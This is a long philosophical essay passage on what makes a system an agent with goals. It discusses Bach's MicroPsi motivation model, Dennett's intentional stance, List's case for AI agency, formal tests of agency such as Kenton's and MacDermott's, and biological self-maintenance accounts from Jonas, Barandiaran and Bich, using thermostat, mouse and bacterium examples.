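The selection threshold keeps the agent from switching back and forth between goals. Suppose the agent is already looking for food when it compares food with water, and the threshold adds a bonus to its current goal. A bonus of 0.1 brings food to 0.28, which is too low to stop the agent from turning to water, but a bonus of 0.25 brings food to 0.43, and the agent keeps looking for food. In MicroPsi the threshold rises with the strength and urgency of the current goal, so an agent in an emergency is hard to distract.

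If the agent reaches the pond several times and finds it dry, its estimate of success might fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Water then scores 0.15, which is lower than food's score, so the agent chooses food. The failures also frustrate its need for competence. This adds a third urge, which the agent might satisfy by practising something easier, as the student did with the dishes.

Nothing in the first section's house set how many points of battery charge a degree of warmth was worth. MicroPsi's weights do set this, and Bach proposes that differences in such parameters account for much of human personality. For example, an agent with high loss and decay for competence and certainty would need constant reassurance and take failures badly, as neurotic people do. The agent doesn't choose its weights, just as people don't choose to be neurotic.

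### From needs to purposes

Bach's account of purposes starts from the problem that an agent responding only to present urges would not look for water until it was already thirsty. Satisfaction comes too late to guide the behaviour that produces it, so the agent has to act on anticipated satisfaction, which requires a model of its own needs. Bach calls the contents of this model purposes. He gives this account in an interview entitled *What Can AI Tell Us about the Human Mind?*, which *Joscha on Self(easier to read version)*, an unofficial compilation of his remarks, transcribes with a link to the recording.

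This sense of "purpose" is narrower than the one in the earlier sections, where a goal's purpose could be any need or further goal it served. In Bach's usage, food has a purpose for the agent only if the agent represents what food will do for it.

His main example is survival. A simple brain can have a need for food or for the absence of pain, but life and death are too complicated for it to have a need for survival. An agent that models its needs can still work out that it must survive to satisfy any of them and plan accordingly, so survival becomes a purpose without being a need. In his 2012 paper, he likewise treats survival as an abstract concept that doesn't belong on the list of demands.

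Purposes also conflict, and Bach holds that the agent makes them compatible by arranging them in a hierarchy. At some point the agent finds a single function, which he calls the ego, that adds up its expected reward over the next 50 to 90 years. Most people also serve purposes above the ego, such as those of their family. In another interview, with Curt Jaimungal on the podcast *Theories of Everything*, Bach describes the hierarchy as what we take ourselves to be, and says that for most people it changes radically when they have children.

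Purposes above the ego are hard to explain in MicroPsi, where every goal must serve one of the agent's needs. If a father gives up a career for his daughter, he might be motivated by a need for affiliation or nurturing, in which case his sacrifice serves his own need, though he would describe it differently. If no such need motivates him, some purposes don't rest on needs. The first explanation fits the architecture better, but the second seems closer to how Bach talks about families and nations, whose purposes he expects people to serve for reasons beyond a fair exchange.

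Bach also gives purposes a causal role. He told the podcaster Jim Rutt, in *EP 334 Worldviews* (2026), that wanting to have eaten by a certain time can cause a series of actions, and that from the agent's perspective the future makes it act. Rutt objected that predictions of the future do the causing. Bach agreed that, physically, a representation of the future has to exist in the present. He therefore answers the old worry about final causes in the same way as Rosenblueth and colleagues did in 1943, except that the present cause is a model of the future rather than an error.

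### A controller with its own set points

In several of the recorded interviews, Bach defines an agent as a controller that generates its own set points and can model the future. An ordinary thermostat does neither. Like the predictive thermostat in the first section, an agent can accept a larger deviation now to reduce the total deviation later. Bach's example is a person who wants a comfortable life and may have to be uncomfortable first.

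Bach gives an evolutionary reason to expect such systems. In an online discussion of his essay on how physical systems can have goals, he argues that a system with enough resources for general computation will on average outperform similar systems if it develops a model that allows goal-directed action. The existence of agents is therefore unsurprising if this advantage outweighs the resources that modelling uses.

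It is less clear what the set-point generator produces. In MicroPsi, the target values of the needs are fixed. The agent forms its own goals by learning which situations satisfy which urges, and it re-ranks those goals from moment to moment. So it generates its set points the way someone with a fixed appetite chooses where to have dinner. A thermostat can't do that, but doing it doesn't make the agent the source of what it ultimately pursues.

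The definition also applies to some unexpected cases. In the same discussion, Bach wrote that nation states are certainly agents, with laws as part of the software that animates them. In one of the recorded interviews, he adds that an agent is not necessarily a thing in the universe but a class of models that we use to interpret parts of it. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his account, in which agency depends on having a set-point generator, which an engineer should be able to find inside the system. If agency instead belongs to an observer's best model of the system, what is inside matters much less.

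Bach defines an agent as a controller with its own set points and a model of the future. This definition does not include a self-model, which a sufficiently capable agent discovers later. By this definition, the claim that needs, purposes and a self-model are sufficient for agency includes more than minimal agency requires. Bach uses the self-model to explain the first-person perspective and how an agent can account for its own decisions when it plans.

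### How an agent finds itself in its own model

Bach's explanation begins with a thermometer placed too close to a heater. Suppose the reading rises by 3 degrees whenever the heater is on. If the set point is 20 and the room is at 18, the heater comes on, the reading rises to 21, and the heater goes off. The reading then falls back to 18 and the heater comes on again. The heater keeps switching on and off as long as the room is between 17 and 20 degrees. A second control loop can stop this by subtracting 3 degrees from the reading while the heater is on, but this requires a model of how the system's heater affects its sensor. The system needs another correction if its switch ages, and a model of hidden changes in the room if people sometimes open a window.

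The system needs a different kind of model for the people at the window. They have preferences and anticipate what will happen, so the system predicts them best by representing them as agents. Bach argues that once the system can model agents, it will find one whose behaviour depends on the contents of the model the system is constructing. Suppose the heater comes on early when the system forecasts a cold night, but stays off when the system revises the forecast. The people in the house can't see these forecasts, so the best explanation is another agent that responds to them. When the system represents that agent, it has a self-model, and Bach takes this to be the origin of the first-person perspective.

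Bach expects the discovery to come before the system understands how its own modelling works, so the system has to guess about itself, as it does about the people. He explains the experience of free will in the same way, as a representation of making decisions under uncertainty. Someone who fully understood a decision process would see only a mechanism, like a stage magician who knows exactly which card the volunteer will choose.

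On this account the controller does the regulating, and the self is a model of the whole agent, including what the agent wants and expects. The model represents a decision-maker but doesn't make the decisions itself. In the online discussion Bach describes the "I" as a story that the brain tells itself and recreates whenever a person reflects on it. The story still has effects, because, as he says in one of the recorded interviews, the system uses its contents to inform its actions and then writes the results back into it.

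Bach does not think that every organism needs such a story. He told Rutt that he was agnostic about whether a bacterium is conscious, though he thought it probably isn't. He said the answer depends partly on whether the bacterium needs an explicit representation of what it is like to be a bacterium. A cat's behaviour is so varied that it would be very hard to hardwire the way engineers hardwire a robot vacuum cleaner, so he concludes that the cat probably achieves coherence by much the same mechanism as he does. This inference to the simplest explanation depends on nobody finding a simpler way to get coherent behaviour.

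The programs don't yet settle whether needs, purposes and a self-model make an agent. Bach's design includes a self-model, but a later version of MicroPsi, intended for conversational agents, had no dynamic self-model that would have given it access to its own feelings. The running system implements needs, urges and motive selection, but not the self-model that is supposed to complete the agent.

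### Motives that serve no need

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, is an influential opponent of the claim that every goal serves a need. In 2009 he distinguished reward-based motivation from what he called architecture-based motivation. An animal may have a mechanism that creates a motive whenever a certain trigger occurs, like a knee-jerk reflex that produces a goal instead of a kick. The animal need not expect or receive any reward for achieving the goal. Natural selection may have preserved the mechanism because animals that had it gained useful knowledge or skills, but this benefit plays no part in the animal's own motivation.

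A toddler may try to put every loose lid she sees on the nearest container. Bach would probably attribute this to two cognitive needs, competence and uncertainty reduction. She gets a reward for competence each time she succeeds, so acquiring a skill can become a goal in its own right, as Bach pointed out in 2012. She also gets a reward for reducing uncertainty when she finds out which lids fit. Such needs account for a great deal of play and curiosity that was hard to explain with older theories of drives, which emphasized hunger and thirst.

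The two accounts make different predictions. If a need for competence drives the toddler, a long run of successes should bring that need's level near its target, and her interest in lids should fade until the level drops again. If the sight of a lid triggers the motive directly, she should reach for the next one however often she has succeeded. An experiment could test this, though it would have to carefully rule out boredom and tiredness. If she kept reaching for lids, a defender of MicroPsi could still add a need for closing containers. But then the claim that every goal answers to a need would mean only that every goal has some cause inside the agent, which Sloman never denied.

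A better reply is to concede that needs are not necessary for having goals, as Sloman's cases show. The sufficiency claim requires only that needs, purposes and a self-model are enough for agency. An architecture-based motive could still compete with the others if the designer gave it a strength, since it has no deviation from a target to determine one. Bach would have to give up the claim that all goals have a purpose. The toddler's goal would have a function, because it helps her learn about containers, but it would serve no need of hers, and she would have no purpose in pursuing it.

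### Which steps Bach argues for

Bach argued briefly to Rutt that human motivation comes from several needs and can't be reduced to a single drive. In particular, he said that minimising free energy (roughly, surprise) is a poor description of what people do. Getting a cup of coffee or finding a life partner depends on the needs, body and surroundings of a particular kind of organism, and he thinks these explain behaviour much better than a general principle does. A defender of the principle could reply, as Rutt suggested, that it operates at a lower level.

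Bach also argues for the value of modelling the future, and for the first steps towards a self-model. The thermometer example shows why a controller would benefit from representing its own sensors and heater. The argument is weaker on how the system gets from correcting for its parts to representing itself as an agent with wants. It could keep adding corrections, one for the heater and another for the switch, and never combine them into a single "I". Bach says the self-model appears once the control problem is complex enough, but doesn't specify how complex, or what would show that a system had reached that point.

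The claim that the self is not the controller rests partly on the logical difference between a model and what it models, which is hard to dispute. He also draws on introspection. He reports that the first-person perspective can disappear in dreams and deep meditation while experience continues, and suggests staring into a mirror for half an hour until the face dissolves into geometry. These observations are some evidence that the mind constructs its picture of the self, but they are little help in deciding whether that picture also takes part in control. If the system uses the picture to choose its actions, the self and the controller may not be clearly separate.

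Bach asserts, without much argument, that the combination amounts to agency and that the set points are the agent's own. The first claim is mostly a matter of definition, and the definition is fairly natural, since a system that anticipates, ranks its goals and revises them after failure does much of what people expect of an agent. The second claim is harder to accept as it stands. Bach describes the set-point generator as intrinsically combined with the controller, but a programmer chose MicroPsi's needs, their targets and their weights, and could replace thirst with a need to count pebbles without changing the rest of the design.

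## The view that an agent is whatever is best explained as one

Bach remarks that an agent is a class of models we use to interpret parts of the universe. This fits badly with the rest of his account, but it is close to the whole view of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024). Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we rely on what the system is made of and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it works as intended, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we credit it with beliefs and desires and expect it to do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. Chess players take the intentional stance towards a chess computer because nobody could work out its next move from the voltages in its circuits in time.

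Dennett also used the intentional stance to define an intentional system, which is in effect an agent. In 2009 he wrote that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. The philosopher Christian List quotes and revises this definition in his account of AI agency, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025).

### From a thermostat to a person

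On Dennett's view, we can say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it to be at 20 degrees. This description adds very little, because "the heater goes on below 20" gives the same predictions. Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat bit by bit, with an eye that can tell when people are shivering, an ear so that they can complain, and the ability to order fuel. The list of rules we would need to predict it gets longer each time, but the description in terms of beliefs and desires stays short, because we can still say that it will do what it can to keep people warm. Eventually we can't manage without that description, though no single addition turned a mere mechanism into something that really has beliefs.

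Dennett puts people at the far end of the same series. He points out that a person consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, and nothing else. So in his view, the only thing that separates a person from a thermostat is how much more the intentional stance explains about the person. The series alone does not support this conclusion. A critic could agree that there is no sharp boundary and still hold that something real, such as inner organisation, increases along the series and makes the stance explain more.

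For Dennett, a system's inner organisation is evidence that it is an agent, but does not make it one. If an engineer opens a robot and finds set points, a goal hierarchy and a self-model, she can expect to predict its behaviour well by attributing goals and beliefs to it, because such parts allow a system to reach the same end by different routes. But the robot is an agent because those predictions succeed. The sufficiency claim is therefore nearly right, though for a different reason from the one its supporters give. Systems with all three parts will usually be agents because of how they behave. A few might barely qualify, because a simpler description predicts them just as well. The house in the first section that has all three may be one of these, since a page of switching rules would predict most of what it does.

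### Explanation as evidence

List thinks this makes agency too much a matter of interpretation. He keeps Dennett's test but treats it as an indicator of agency. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but the ability doesn't consist in having the licence. Similarly, successful intentional explanations of a system are evidence of a capacity that the system has whether or not anybody explains it. The evidence is especially strong if we can't explain the behaviour without attributing beliefs and goals to the system. List compares this to the case for gravity, which we accept because it explains how physical systems behave.

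He then argues that many AI systems are intentional agents, with beliefs and desires. Describing such a system only by its low-level algorithm would not capture what it can do, just as a record of firing neurons would not explain why someone votes or shows up for work. In both cases, the lower-level description can be true without making the higher-level one false. One objection is that language models may lack stable beliefs, because they give inconsistent answers to different users and their training only rewards text that fits the input statistically. List replies that a system might still develop belief-like states in training because an accurate picture of the world helps it to predict. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question.

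The argument depends on when an intentional explanation is indispensable. List doesn't credit a chess computer or a thermostat with free will, because we can explain both well without treating them as making choices. He would treat an AI system differently if its complexity made other explanations infeasible in practice. But feasibility depends on who is explaining. An analyst with better tools might one day explain a system without the beliefs and goals that we need to explain it now, even though the system hadn't changed. List can accept this, because on his view the analyst would have removed some evidence of agency and not the agency itself. Complexity alone also isn't enough, since weather is too complex to predict far ahead and crediting it with desires doesn't help. Intentional explanations have to succeed where others fail. List gives general reasons to expect this of AI systems but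 doesn't compare explanations of any particular one.

### Systems that would act differently in a different world

Terms such as "useful" and "well explained" are vague, and some researchers have tried to replace them with something an experimenter could check. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, start from Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent. A firm chooses a price because it expects a profit, and would choose another if its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. (A policy is a rule for which action to take in which situation.)

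In their main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

going right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

going left: (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

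So the mouse should go right. Suppose an experimenter lowers *q* to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also switch if the experimenter changes only the ice, so that *p* is 0.25. If both change, going right is best again. A clockwork toy that always rolls right does as well as the mouse at the start, but it never adapts, so it isn't an agent.

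These experiments also help to identify the goal. A mouse that only wanted to be in the right-hand square would respond to changes in the ice but not to changes in the cheese's location. The experimenter can also make the chance of cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

An ordinary thermostat fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on at 17 degrees and leave it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues hold that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it, since its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The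 training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy does not change after training.

The house that tests its own heater could do better than the thermostat. It could compare how the temperature changes with the device on and off, discover that the device now cools the room, and leave it off. Its self-model helps it to qualify as an agent, but the definition doesn't require one. Ashby's homeostat also seems to qualify, because after he reversed a connection, it tried random settings until it was stable again. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) develops Kenton's definition into a stricter notion called functional agency. This requires the system to represent how its actions are related to outcomes, which the homeostat does not do. Functional agency comes in degrees and concerns only the choice of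 means, so a system can have a lot of it while pursuing a goal that someone else specified.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, stay closer to Dennett by measuring prediction itself. They measure how much better we predict a system's behaviour when we assume that it pursues a particular goal than when we assume that it acts at random. They allow for any level of success at the goal, since agents vary in competence, and otherwise assume as little as possible about the behaviour.

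Suppose there is no ice, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can see it. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the goal-based prediction has the form

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β represents competence and is zero for a mouse that moves at random. The best prediction has a probability of 0.8, which requires e^2β = 4, so β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The accuracy of a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

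assuming the goal: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

assuming random movement: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that goes to it half the time scores zero.

This measure can give a misleadingly high score to a system that succeeds without adapting. The clockwork toy scores 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right, but zero if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend on the circumstances in which we observe the system, and suggest that measuring them under experimental changes like Kenton's might help. Their measure has the advantage of coming in degrees. It also doesn't require the modeller to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as mechanisms. They show that Kenton's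 procedure finds an agent in a diagram of the mouse with these labels, but not in an equivalent diagram without them.

### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on choices of this kind. They take four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that applying each one requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. They call the four choices together a frame of reference.

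| Condition | What we have to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is distinct from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | A person using a stick, with or without the stick |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which causal variables to include | A causal model that contains an agent under one choice of variables and none under another |
| It has a goal | What counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal | A broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees |
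| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs |

A thermostat that turns the heater on at 17 degrees and off at 21 adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rule counts. Whether it passes Kenton's test depends on whether we consider the thermostat alone or include its designers. Kenton and colleagues partly accept this point, noting that which variables count as decisions or utilities depends on what else is in the model.

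Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that agency would then be a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They look at mechanisms instead, and hold that a system can be an agent only if its own past activity changes how it transforms information. But their own classification shows how hard it is to avoid choosing a frame. It puts on/off thermostats in the lowest class, which has no memory, and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also only switch on and off, in the class above.

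Their objection also needs a further premise, because something can be relative to a frame of reference and still be objective. A car's speed depends on the frame, but it is an objective fact that the car is moving at 50 kilometres an hour relative to the road. Agency might be objective in the same way once we have chosen a boundary and a set of variables. The greater threat to objectivity is Abel and colleagues' claim that this choice is arbitrary. They show that several choices are often plausible, but not that all are equally good, and they leave a formal proof to future work. They also suggest that Dennett's view could provide a principle for choosing, which is to favour the frame that predicts or explains best. We should include the designers in the frame if we want to explain why thermostats suit the devices they control, but we can leave them out if we only want to predict what a particular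 thermostat will do tonight.

### Rocks, thermostats and lookup tables

A common complaint about Dennett's view is that it counts far too many things as agents. We can describe a rock as wanting to roll downhill, for example. Dennett replies that the intentional stance has to be useful, and gravity already predicts what the rock will do. A thermostat is harder to exclude. Kagan and colleagues think most people would deny that it is a true agent, whereas Dennett has to say that it is a very slight one. This seems acceptable for minimal agency, which requires so little. It would be much stranger if every agent were morally responsible for its actions, but List thinks responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought.

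A harder case is a system that behaves like an agent without doing anything like thinking. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and just looks up what to say next. For the mouse without ice, a table with two entries is enough: the mouse goes left if the cheese is on the left, and right if it is on the right. This table gets the maximum score of 0.69, but it fails Kenton's test because its entries would stay the same if the floor started carrying the mouse the wrong way.

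A larger table could pass. On each trial, the cheese is on one of two sides and the mouse either gets it or doesn't, so each trial has four possible outcomes. Twenty trials therefore have 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, possible histories. A table with entries for all of them could change direction after a run of failures exactly as a learning mouse would.

A defender of Dennett could accept that this table is an agent and point out that nobody could build such a table for anything as varied as human life. They could also appeal to where the entries came from. Kenton and colleagues observe that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, and some process had to work out the table's trillion good moves. This plausibly explains why the table behaves so well, but it makes agency depend on a system's history as well as its behaviour. The example challenges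 the idea that a system's internal workings matter only as evidence, but it doesn't refute the sufficiency claim, since the table has no goal hierarchy or self-model.

### Several goals for the same behaviour

Even if we agree that a system is an agent, we may not be able to infer its goal from its behaviour. Abel and colleagues cite a classic result from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour: anything a system does is consistent with indifference to every outcome. MacDermott's measure gives indifference a score of zero, because indifference predicts no particular behaviour, but the measure has a similar problem. The mouse scores 0.19 for both the goal of getting the cheese and the goal of avoiding it, because the measure allows for systems that reliably fail. MacDermott and colleagues note that they could fix this by making the score negative for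 worse-than-random performance. Any fixed policy also fits the goal of producing exactly the actions it produces, so they see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

One of their experiments shows a subtler version of the problem. They computed the best policies for a simulated world of 40 squares, in which the agent has to reach a goal region without going over a cliff. When they lengthened the region from one square to four, the score for the actual goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies could now succeed, so success was weaker evidence of pursuing the goal. But when an algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better than the goal it was optimal for.

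More experiments can rule out some of these rival goals, as moving the cheese did for the mouse, but no experiment can distinguish between two goals that would lead to the same action in every possible circumstance. Dennett accepted that in such cases there may be no fact about which goal the system has.

Realists reply that the system's internal representations settle the question. From outside, the two conflicting control loops described earlier seemed to have a goal of about 15, but someone who looked inside would find set points of 10 and 20, and no 15. From these set points, they could also predict that the variable would move to 9.9 or 19.8 if one loop failed, which they could not predict from a goal of 15. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that if researchers could reverse-engineer what a neural network has learned, they might be able to identify its goals in a way that still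 holds when circumstances change. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues thought that such work was still in its infancy.

Dennett could accept all this, because a broken loop is just another circumstance in which to observe the system, and we predict what happens better by attributing two goals to the system than by attributing one. To disagree with him, the realist has to say that the set points would be the loops' goals even if no difference in behaviour ever revealed them. List's account of causal control offers some support. On this account, a state causes an action if the action wouldn't have happened without the state and would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. The set points of 10 and 20 make this kind of difference to the loops' outputs, but no state corresponds to 15.

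It is less clear what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. A state in the mouse's brain that steers it towards cheese might represent cheese or only a certain smell, just as the searcher's standard might have been for pins or for small shiny things. For Dennett, a state represents whatever makes the best sense of the system's behaviour as a whole. If he is right, the realist can't use representations to choose between interpretations, because what they represent already depends on an interpretation. To avoid this circle, the realist needs something else to determine what a state represents, such as what normally causes it or what it has helped the animal obtain in the past.

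## The view that only self-maintaining systems have purposes

A target-seeking torpedo explodes if it hits its ship, and runs out of fuel and sinks if it misses. The navy cares which happens, but neither outcome is better for the torpedo. In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas centred a critique of cybernetics on this point, arguing that a feedback machine has a target but no needs. Bich (2024) summarises the argument in *Organisational teleology 2.0* by saying that a feedback mechanism taken by itself serves a purpose but does not have one of its own.

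Jonas thought that an animal differs from a machine because it has to keep acting in order to exist. A machine exists whether it is running or switched off, but an animal that stops replacing its own tissue soon dies. Its continued existence is therefore a goal that nobody had to assign to it, and food and warmth are good for it because they serve that goal. Jonas also connected need with feeling, but the theories of agency that grew out of his critique mostly leave feeling aside and focus on what kind of organisation gives a system something to lose.

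### Three conditions, a bacterium and a thermostat

Barandiaran and colleagues consider three conditions necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. The system must define its own boundary (individuality), it must be the active source of its interaction with its surroundings (interactional asymmetry), and it must regulate that interaction by norms of its own (normativity). Their model case is a bacterium swimming towards food.

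A bacterium such as *E. coli* senses only whether the concentration of sugar is rising or falling as it swims, not where the sugar is. It changes direction less often while the concentration rises. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, for two seconds at a stretch if the concentration is rising and one second if it isn't. If half its stretches happen to lead towards the sugar, every two stretches take it, on average, 40 micrometres forward and 20 back, so it makes progress without any representation of its own position.

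The bacterium meets the individuality condition because it makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. A thermostat doesn't meet the condition. Its parts form a unit because a manufacturer assembled them and its users find the unit convenient, much as a desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace". Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every system needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer would need another, without end. They avoid this regress with a criterion that needs no observer. A process belongs to the system if it depends on other processes in the system and helps to sustain at least one of them. The sugar supply sustains the bacterium but doesn't depend on it, so it is part of the environment.

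This criterion is a partial answer to Abel and colleagues, who hold that the boundary of an agent is always a matter of choice. It rules out arbitrary collections like the workplace, but it sets no minimum strength for the dependence between parts. Some gut bacteria help to feed the animal that feeds them, so an observer still has to decide whether they count as part of the agent.

Interactional asymmetry is harder to define than it looks. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. One might look for statistical evidence that changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings, but a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on modulation, which they write as:

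dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

*S* is the state of the system and *E* is the state of its environment. In the first two equations, the system and environment affect each other, so there is no asymmetry. In the third, the system also changes *p*, one of the conditions under which they interact, for some period. The diver's leg muscles change *p* by pushing her off the rock into the air, and gravity then makes her fall. The bacterium changes *p* when it reverses its flagella, the filaments that propel it. A thermostat seems to satisfy the equations too, since it changes whether a heater is warming the room. But Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition for the other conditions, so they could reply that the thermostat is not an individual and therefore can't be the source of the change.

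Normativity concerns the difference between success and failure. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity, but a bacterium can fail to find sugar, and if it fails for long enough it dies. What counts as failure here depends on what the bacterium needs to maintain itself. If a room stays at 12 degrees when the dial is set to 20, the thermostat has failed only by the occupants' standard, because it lasts just as well in a cold room.

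Two more cases show why Barandiaran and colleagues require all three conditions. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body but follow no norm, so they aren't actions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten gets what it needs, but the mother produces the interaction, so the kitten isn't its agent. In this sense, a system is an agent in a particular interaction, and the same kitten is an agent later when it crawls towards the milk.

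The bacterium is a less secure example than it seems. Barandiaran and colleagues specify a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, and they hold that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the whole acts on the agent as an outside constraint. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* also swims towards some sugar-like chemicals that it can't use as food. To that extent, its steering responds to the chemical rather than to the cell's need for food, as a thermostat responds to the reading on its sensor. A defender can reasonably reply that the steering mechanism still belongs to a body that rebuilds it and usually benefits from it, but this reply relies mostly on the body's self-maintenance and little on how the steering works.

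### Parts that rebuild one another

Theorists of biological organisation describe self-maintenance more exactly with the idea of closure of constraints. A constraint is a structure that channels a process and stays the same while the process lasts. A pipe is a constraint on the water flowing through it, which would otherwise spread in all directions. The pipe may rust over the years, but it doesn't change noticeably in the minute the water takes to pass through.

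In a cell, enzymes constrain chemical reactions in this way. Some of them direct the breakdown of sugar so that the cell can use the energy. Enzymes wear out, and the cell replaces them using ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins. Ribosomes are also constraints that wear out, and replacing them takes proteins that existing ribosomes assemble and energy that enzymes release from sugar. A membrane keeps all of this close enough together to react, and other enzymes make the material for the membrane. If we trace what any of these constraints depends on, we eventually return to it. The cell still takes in matter and energy from outside, so only the structures that channel them form a closed circle.

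A house with a thermostat has constraints, but they don't maintain one another. The wires channel current to the heater and the walls slow the escape of heat, but the heater doesn't repair the wires and the wires don't rebuild the walls. An electrician and a builder have to install and repair these parts.

Bich and Matteo Mossio had earlier argued that closure gives organisms purposes. An organism's activity helps keep it in existence, so what it does partly explains why it exists. Purposes are supposed to explain things in this way, and the explanation doesn't require a future event to act on the present. In some evolutionary theories, natural selection provides a similar circle, because a trait exists thanks to what it did for its owner's ancestors. Bich finds the circle within a single living organism, and thinks the evolutionary theories presuppose such organisms.

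### From production to control

Bich now thinks closure alone is too weak a basis. On some interpretations, a whirlpool constrains the movement of its water and so helps to keep itself going. Ecosystems may also have closure, since their members maintain conditions for one another. But few people would say that a whirlpool or a forest pursues goals. The theory also explained too little about organisms. It treated a system as either maintaining itself or not, so it couldn't account for choosing between ways of staying alive, or for making a mistake and correcting it.

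Closure leaves out the fact that cells don't run all their processes all the time. They make a given protein when they need it, and they divide at some moments and not at others. Suppose a cell gets 30 units of energy an hour and uses 20 to replace worn-out parts and 10 to prepare for division. Then sugar runs low and the supply drops to 20. If the cell keeps splitting its energy in the same proportions, it puts only 13.3 units into replacement and wears out faster than it can rebuild. If it stops preparing to divide, it has just enough energy for repairs. The cell has closure when the shortage begins in either case, but it is likely to still have closure the next day only if it stops preparing to divide.

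The second cell needs what Bich calls regulatory control, in which some constraints act on other constraints. A kinase, for example, is an enzyme that can switch other enzymes on or off when a signal molecule is present. It responds to the state of the cell or its surroundings by changing what the production machinery does, but channels no food or building material itself. At a larger scale, such controls put the whole organism into a regime such as feeding, rest, growth or reproduction, and prioritize the activities that belong to that regime.

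This adds pursuing a purpose to Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one. An enzyme serves a purpose, the cell it helps to maintain has one, and a cell that changes its activities to suit the circumstances also pursues it. Bich uses a control requirement to exclude whirlpools, which have a single constraint and no parts with different jobs. He thinks ecosystems probably lack regulatory control but leaves the question open.

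Most of this fits William Powers's account of control. A signal that ranks repair above division does the same job as the rule in the first section that lowered the room's target when the battery ran down. Bich also discusses allostasis, in which an organism responds to stress by shifting the range within which it holds a variable. This amounts to a higher level resetting a lower set point. His theory therefore requires something very close to a goal hierarchy, but it adds that the hierarchy must belong to a system whose parts it helps maintain. Bich mentions two philosophers, González de Prado and Saborido, who ground purpose in regulation itself because regulating involves selecting one state over others. If they are right, this requirement is unnecessary. Bich keeps it because he thinks, as Jonas did, that a regulator considered apart from any such system has no goal of its own.

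### Goals as constraints on behaviour

Most of what animals do has no immediate effect on their metabolism, so a theory based on cells needs some way to explain behaviour. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama start from habits, which strengthen themselves through use. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but over a lifetime habits come to depend on one another and form a network that can thrive or break down. They take preserving this network to be the most general goal of behaviour, alongside the body's need to stay alive.

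Particular goals are then second-order constraints, which shape how habits and movements combine but are not movements themselves. Barandiaran and Rama compare a goal to a hollow in an elastic sheet on which a ball is rolling. The hollow doesn't push the ball, but it determines where the ball tends to end up, and the ball's weight changes the sheet as it rolls. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a state towards which a system tends. Barandiaran and Rama avoid saying that every attractor is a goal. If every attractor were a goal, no system could fail, because wherever it ended up would count as its goal, and death would be the main goal of every living thing.

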